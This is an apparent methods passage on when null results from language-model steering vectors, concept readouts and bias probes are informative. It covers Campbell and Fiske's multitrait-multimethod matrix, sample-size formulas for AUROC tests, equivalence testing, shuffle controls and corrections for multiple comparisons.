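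We can separate the effect of overlap between vectors from a preference for certain answers by subtracting from each confusion rate how often the model gives that answer after other injections, then correlating the result with the cosines at the injected layers. Shuffling the concept names in the cosine matrix gives a p-value, as it did for comparing layers. Nine concepts form only 36 pairs, so a study of this question should include more concepts, with some deliberately close pairs. It should also confirm that each vector steers text towards its own concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confirmed this, and their "cat" vector made the model talk about cats. A bad vector is therefore unlikely to explain the failure to identify "cats", but without the cosines we can't tell whether overlap or a preference for other answers caused it.

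## When a null cross-concept result is informative

In a no-cross-effect result, happiness shows no relation to interest, and in a no-specificity result, a measure of happiness follows the happiness readout no more closely than it follows the interest readout. Either result may come from the model itself, but it can also come from a faulty readout, texts in which interest hardly varies, or too few texts.

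### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists met this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. A good measure of a trait should meet four criteria:

- It correlates clearly with a measure of the same trait by another method.
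- That correlation is higher than its correlations with other traits measured by other methods.
- That correlation is also higher than its correlations with other traits measured by the same method.
- The traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion is convergent validity, and the other three are discriminant validity. Most of the published tests that Campbell and Fiske examined failed at least one of the four. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 when classmates rated both. A word-association test of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the classmates' ratings of courtesy, and at 0.14 with their ratings of honesty. The last two correlations are a no-specificity result, but we can learn little about courtesy from them because the association test had a reliability of only 0.28. It could not have correlated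 above about 0.53 even with a perfect measure.

The methods for measuring a concept could be a readout, a self-rating and a human label. Two readouts built from the same generator's stories share a method, so part of the correlation between them may come from the stories. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of the framework, applies the same comparisons to correlations between latent traits, which a statistical model infers from several indicators of each trait.

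Campbell and Fiske also point out that a measure can be shown to differ only from the traits included in the matrix. They expect a test of social poise to differ easily from a test of aesthetic interests, and recommend comparing it with a test of leadership too. A happiness readout that does not depend on whether a text is in French has likewise passed an easy test.

### When no cross-effect supports specificity

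A null cross-concept result is informative only if the readout or steering vector works on its own concept, in the same texts and at the same layer, and the neighbouring concept varies enough to detect. In the running example, the noise is 0.3 and the happiness direction has a cosine of 0.6 with interest. If the interested texts have a full unit more interest than the others, the happiness projection separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92. If the difference is only 0.2 units, the AUROC is 0.61, and a test with 100 texts would miss the effect about 40% of the time. Human ratings can confirm that interest varied as much as the researcher intended.

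The directions must also overlap enough for us to expect steering with one to change ratings of the other concept. Suppose the interest and happiness directions have a cosine of 0.02, and steering with the interest direction raises an interest rating by 2 points. From overlap alone, we would expect steering with the happiness direction to raise that rating by only 0.04 points, so almost any system would give a null result. That result is still informative if the model might have learned a link between the concepts, but not if the concepts are unrelated and their directions are perpendicular.

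For a readout trained to ignore interest, the cosine no longer predicts the leak, but a plain projection can show whether the test is able to detect one. Suppose that, on the same texts, a unit of interest raises the plain projection by 0.6 but changes the trained readout by less than 0.1. The rise in the plain projection shows that the texts and sample size were good enough to reveal a leak. The trained readout's null result therefore supports its specificity and shows that the activations distinguish the concepts, though later layers may not use the difference.

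Finally, the interval around the result must exclude the predicted leak. Suppose steering with the interest direction raises the interest rating by 2 points, and the happiness and interest directions have a cosine of 0.3. By the formula from the steering experiments, steering with happiness should raise the interest rating by 0.6 through overlap alone. If a study instead measures a change of 0 with a 90% interval of ±0.2, the interval excludes 0.6, so the result is evidence that later layers keep happiness from affecting interest. If the interval is ±0.8, the result is compatible with both complete separation and the full leak, and narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take 16 times as many texts.

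The predicted leak is also an estimate. If the own effect of 2 points has a standard error of 0.3, the predicted leak has a standard error of 0.09, ignoring any error in the cosine. In the more precise study, the measured change minus the predicted leak is then −0.6, with a 90% interval from −0.85 to −0.35. This interval still excludes 0, so the conclusion doesn't change.

### When no specificity counts against the system

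Suppose a model's happiness ratings correlate at 0.30 with its happiness readout and at 0.28 with its interest readout. Whether this small gap counts against the ratings depends on the gap we would expect from a perfectly specific rating. If a rating depends only on what the happiness readout measures, its correlation with the interest readout is r·q, where r is its correlation with the happiness readout and q is the correlation between the two readouts' scores. The expected gap is therefore r·(1 − q). For r = 0.30, this is 0.15 when q is 0.5 but only 0.03 when q is 0.9. Detecting a gap of 0.15 takes about 250 conversations and detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 1,260, using the standard large-sample formula with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

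q has to come from the scores because it can be much higher than the cosine, as it was in the toy model. When the directions are nearly identical, q is close to 1 and a specific rating looks no different from an unspecific one. Unmixing the readouts beforehand lowers q and increases the difference between the two.

The result can even reverse if one readout is more accurate than the other. Suppose a rating follows only happiness, with a correlation of 0.6, and happiness and interest correlate at 0.7 across the conversations. If the happiness readout correlates at 0.5 with happiness, the interest readout correlates at 0.9 with interest, and their errors are independent, then the rating correlates at 0.30 with the happiness readout and 0.38 with the interest readout. The rating would seem to follow interest even though the model reported its happiness correctly. Martorell and Bianchi found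 that happiness ratings followed an interest probe more closely than a happiness probe, but this is evidence against the ratings only if both probes are valid.

Campbell and Fiske describe an informative null result. Three subtests of a social intelligence test correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with mental alertness subtests that used a different kind of task. The mental alertness subtests correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with each other, so the tasks could measure something consistently, but the results showed no sign of a separate social intelligence.

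If the rating follows neither readout, the problem is a lack of convergence, and there is no point in comparing the readouts. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for failed convergence: both methods are inadequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. If a happiness rating doesn't follow the happiness readout, the third explanation would mean that the model's reports and its activations involve different properties, both of which we call happiness.

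### Falsifying discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske judged their matrices mostly by inspection and thought it was too early for summary statistics. Coston's test adds an error rate by requiring a score to predict its intended outcome significantly better than a wrong one. A score that fails this test may still be specific, so the result is inconclusive.

The test gives an inconclusive result at least 95% of the time for a readout that isn't specific, but it can also give one for a readout that is. If half of all readouts were specific and the test recognised only 30% of those, about 42% of the inconclusive results would come from specific readouts. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't make a readout 95% likely to be unspecific.

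Coston applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS had an AUROC of 0.70 for re-arrest within two years and 0.68 for whether the defendant was Black. The p-value for predicting re-arrest better than race was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025, which was corrected for two tests. The result was therefore inconclusive, and such a narrow miss is hardly evidence that COMPAS predicts race as well as it predicts re-arrest.

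### Decision table

The table gives the conclusion for each null result, where A is the target concept and B is its neighbour. A study should satisfy all the conditions before drawing the conclusion in the last row for its null.

| Null result | State of the evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No cross-effect | A's readout or steering fails on A, or nobody checked | None; a broken tool gives the same null |
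| No cross-effect | B hardly varied, or steering B doesn't move the measure of B | None about B |
| No cross-effect | A and B are unrelated and their directions perpendicular | Weak; almost any system would pass |
| No cross-effect | The interval includes the predicted leak | Underpowered; report the interval |
| No cross-effect | The tools work, B varied, and the interval excludes a sizeable predicted leak | Evidence that A is separate from B |
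| No specificity | The measure follows neither readout | The measure or A's readout fails; specificity is untested |
| No specificity | One readout is invalid or much noisier than the other | The fault may lie in the readouts |
| No specificity | The two readouts give nearly the same scores | None; any system would give this null |
| No specificity | The interval includes the gap expected from a specific measure | Underpowered; report the interval |
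| No specificity | Both readouts are valid and distinct, and the interval excludes the expected gap | Evidence that the measure doesn't separate A from B |

### How many examples a null needs

Hai and Li calculate when a test of a bias probe has enough examples to detect a relation. They recommend calling a null result below their detection threshold "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

When a fixed readout's scores have no relation to the labels, the AUROC on held-out examples averages 0.5 and has variance

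σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With n examples split evenly, this is about 1/(3n). With 100 examples, the true AUROC must be about 0.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level to succeed 80% of the time.

The true AUROC depends on the separation s between the classes, in units of the noise, and on the share α of examples that are informative. In Hai and Li's setting, a sentence about "a man" or "a woman" is informative about gender, while one about "a person" is neutral and gets a random label. They assume that neutral sentences lie halfway between the two classes. If we pick a random positive and a random negative example, both are informative with probability α², and the best readout ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one is informative with probability 2α(1 − α), and then the separation is only s/2. If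 neither is informative, the ranking is a coin flip. Adding these up gives what Hai and Li call the purity law:

AUROC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

A test finds the relation with the desired power if this AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least (z₁ + z₂)·σ₀. Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. When s is small, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 by about s·α/(2√π), and solving for n gives

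n ≈ (2.05·(z₁ + z₂)/(s·α))².

For s = 0.2 and α = 1, the test needs (2.05 × 2.487/0.2)², or about 650, held-out examples. Solving the formula for α gives the detectability threshold, which is the smallest informative share that a test with n examples can detect.

For interest leaking into a happiness projection, the separation s is the cosine divided by the noise. With a noise of 0.3, a separation of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.06. At a cosine of 0.3, about 30 texts are enough. These numbers apply to texts with the same level of happiness. Testing the happy texts and the others separately requires that many texts in each group, while averaging the two AUROCs requires that many in total.

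The informative share matters as much as the separation. If a researcher asks a model for interested and bored replies, but only 30% of the replies show either, the required number of examples rises by a factor of 11, to about 7,200. The short formula fails when s is large and α is small, as the last row below shows, so the general condition is safer in that case.

| Separation s | Informative share α | AUROC of the best readout | Examples, short formula | Examples, general condition |
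|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.556 | 650 | 650 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.517 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.581 | 290 | 310 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.595 | 40 | 230 |

Cross-validation needs more examples because it trains each probe on the labels of the other folds, so the scores and labels are no longer independent. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that cross-validation raised the standard deviation of the AUROC by a factor of 1.17 to 1.31. They use 1.4 to be safe, which multiplies the number of examples by 1.96, so the first row becomes about 1,270. With this correction, their test gave false positives in 1.7% to 4.1% of runs, whereas treating five random splits of the same data as independent experiments gave false positives in 22% to 37%.

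### How well the formulas hold up

Hai and Li tested the purity law on four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence was informative, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000. With 300 sentences, 30% of them informative, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, while the law predicted about 0.755. We expect trained probes to fall somewhat short, since the law gives the maximum AUROC. Averaged over nine shares of informative sentences, the error had a median of 0.015 across combinations and never exceeded 0.048.

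These experiments confirm the role of α much better than that of s. The measured separations ranged from 8 to 40, and the predicted AUROC hardly changes with s in that range. The estimate of 650 examples for s = 0.2 therefore relies on the mathematics and simulations. In the simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted informative share to succeed half the time, because they also had to learn the direction. By the formula, that is equivalent to needing 4 to 6 times as many examples. A readout fixed in advance does not need these extra examples.

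The theory also assumes Gaussian clusters with equal noise, and the main experiments used templated English sentences with two groups per attribute. Five of the six models date from 2018 or 2019. Paraphrasing the sentences roughly halved the separations, so a sample size based on templates is likely to be too small for natural text.

Sentences that seem neutral may also contain traces of a concept. Hai and Li applied gender probes, trained only on sentences with gender markers, to unmarked sentences about people in various occupations. The probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. Texts that a researcher labels as lacking interest could similarly contain traces of it, and the test would then compare texts with more interest to texts with less.

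### Equivalence tests

A study with enough power is unlikely to miss a leak, but a non-significant result still doesn't show that the leak is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often take such a result to mean there is no effect. Both steering studies above had non-significant results, but only one ruled out the predicted leak.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true effect lies outside a margin chosen before the experiment, so the researcher needs evidence that the effect lies inside it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against effects at or below the negative margin and the other against effects at or above the positive margin. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence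 interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 0.3 points, half of the predicted leak, the steering study with an interval of ±0.2 passes and the one with ±0.8 fails.

The predicted leak is a natural basis for the margin, because an effect well below it can't be the full effect of overlap. Studies without such a prediction need another basis. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes across ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice a tolerance it had measured between layers. The choice of margin can decide the outcome. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of model designs were equivalent in loss at a margin of 0.02, and all 10 were at 0.03. The paper also included a design that should have failed. Its loss differed by 0.033, so the measurements were sensitive enough to find a difference.

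A researcher who has no margin can report the smallest one the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but warns that such a margin only excludes larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. One of its replications estimated an effect of −0.08 standard deviations but could exclude only effects beyond 0.43, so the paper calls it inconclusive. The paper also reports the smallest effect each experiment would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This is 0.34 points for the first steering study and 1.36 for the second, so the second could have detected only an effect more than twice the predicted leak.

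With very large samples, by contrast, even negligible effects can be statistically significant, as was expected in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials. With 11,000 independent texts split evenly, the standard deviation of a null AUROC is 0.0055, so an AUROC of 0.51 is significantly above chance. In the running example, that AUROC would correspond to a crosstalk of about 0.01. Such a leak is real but harmless for most purposes, and an equivalence test would show that it is small.

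Showing that a separation is close to chance takes more data than detecting one. Detecting a separation of 0.2 took 650 examples. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, showing that it lies within the same distance of chance in either direction takes about 900 examples for 80% power.

Adding test examples reduces uncertainty only if the uncertainty comes from variation between examples. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two training methods whose AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, based on two training runs each. Retraining a network with a new random seed gives a somewhat different AUROC, and a larger test set can't reduce that variation. Even if the methods were identical, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01, and 80% power would take twelve runs per method. Similarly, to claim that a certain way of building readouts avoids crosstalk, a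 researcher has to build several readouts from separate samples of texts. A claim about one finished readout only needs to account for variation between test texts, and Klein used an equivalence test of this kind to decide which readouts were equally accurate.

### Shuffled labels and shuffled concepts

A shuffled-label control gives the distribution of the AUROC under no crosstalk. For a cross-concept test, the control shuffles the interest labels many times among the happy texts and separately among the others, which preserves the association between the concepts. If the texts are turns from the same conversations, the control should treat each conversation as a unit, because its turns resemble each other.

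Hai and Li ran a similar control by training linear and nonlinear classifiers on neutral sentences with random labels. None of the 72 tests detected a relation, and every AUROC was within 0.069 of 0.5. This rules out one source of false positives. It doesn't show that a test would detect a real leak, because a test that can't detect leaks would also find nothing with random labels. To check this, one can add a leak of known size and see whether the test detects it. For example, one can add 0.3 times the interest label to each happiness score, scaled so that a unit of happiness counts as 1.

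Shuffling concepts tests whether a model's self-ratings are specific to each concept. Suppose a model rates itself on 20 concepts, and each concept has a readout. We compute how much more strongly each rating correlates with its own readout than with the other 19, and average over the concepts. We then repeatedly shuffle which readout belongs to which concept and recompute the average. If the ratings are specific, the real pairing should give a higher average than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

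Shuffling across all 20 concepts makes the test too easy. Ratings that only distinguish pleasant from unpleasant concepts would pass, because most shuffled pairs would mix the two. Shuffling only within groups of neighbours, such as happiness, interest, calm and contentment, tests whether the ratings distinguish similar concepts. Three groups of four concepts have 13,824 orderings, enough for a very small p-value.

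For each example, Coston's version for several outcomes ranks the prediction errors for the intended and unintended outcomes, then shuffles the outcomes' names to see what ranks chance would give. In the law-school data, gender was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 46% of applicants, compared with 25% by chance, so the score was specific with respect to gender. Race was the best predicted for 91%, which may only reflect the unequal group sizes discussed earlier.

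### Many pairs and layers

Twenty concepts form 190 pairs. If none of them leaked, testing each pair at the 5% level would still find about 10 leaks by chance. In Hai and Li's noise data, sets of 24 uncorrected tests contained at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. With the 1.4 factor and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, that rate fell to 3% or less in their larger simulations. Holm's method, which Coston uses, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Of 162 detections in Hai and Li's test of the purity law, 159 survived Benjamini–Hochberg and 109 survived Bonferroni.

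All of these corrections reduce false claims that a leak exists, but they also make nulls more common. A Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs raises the number of examples needed for 80% power from 650 to about 1,950. Finding no significant pairs after correction is therefore weaker evidence of specificity than finding none without it.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when the claim is that every pair leaks less than the margin, because every pair must then pass at the 5% level. This requirement lowers power, so if ten independent tests each have 80% power, all ten pass only 11% of the time. A researcher who instead picks out the pairs that passed and calls those separate does need a correction, because each pair that leaks at least as much as the margin had up to a 5% chance of passing.

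Choosing a layer by its result can create a false null, just as it can create a false detection. Suppose a happiness readout has a true AUROC of 0.56 for interest at all 32 layers, each measured on 650 texts. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 32 measured AUROCs would average 0.51, and a study that reported only that layer would seem to show no crosstalk. A study should choose the layer using other data, or base any claim of no crosstalk on the layer with the highest AUROC.
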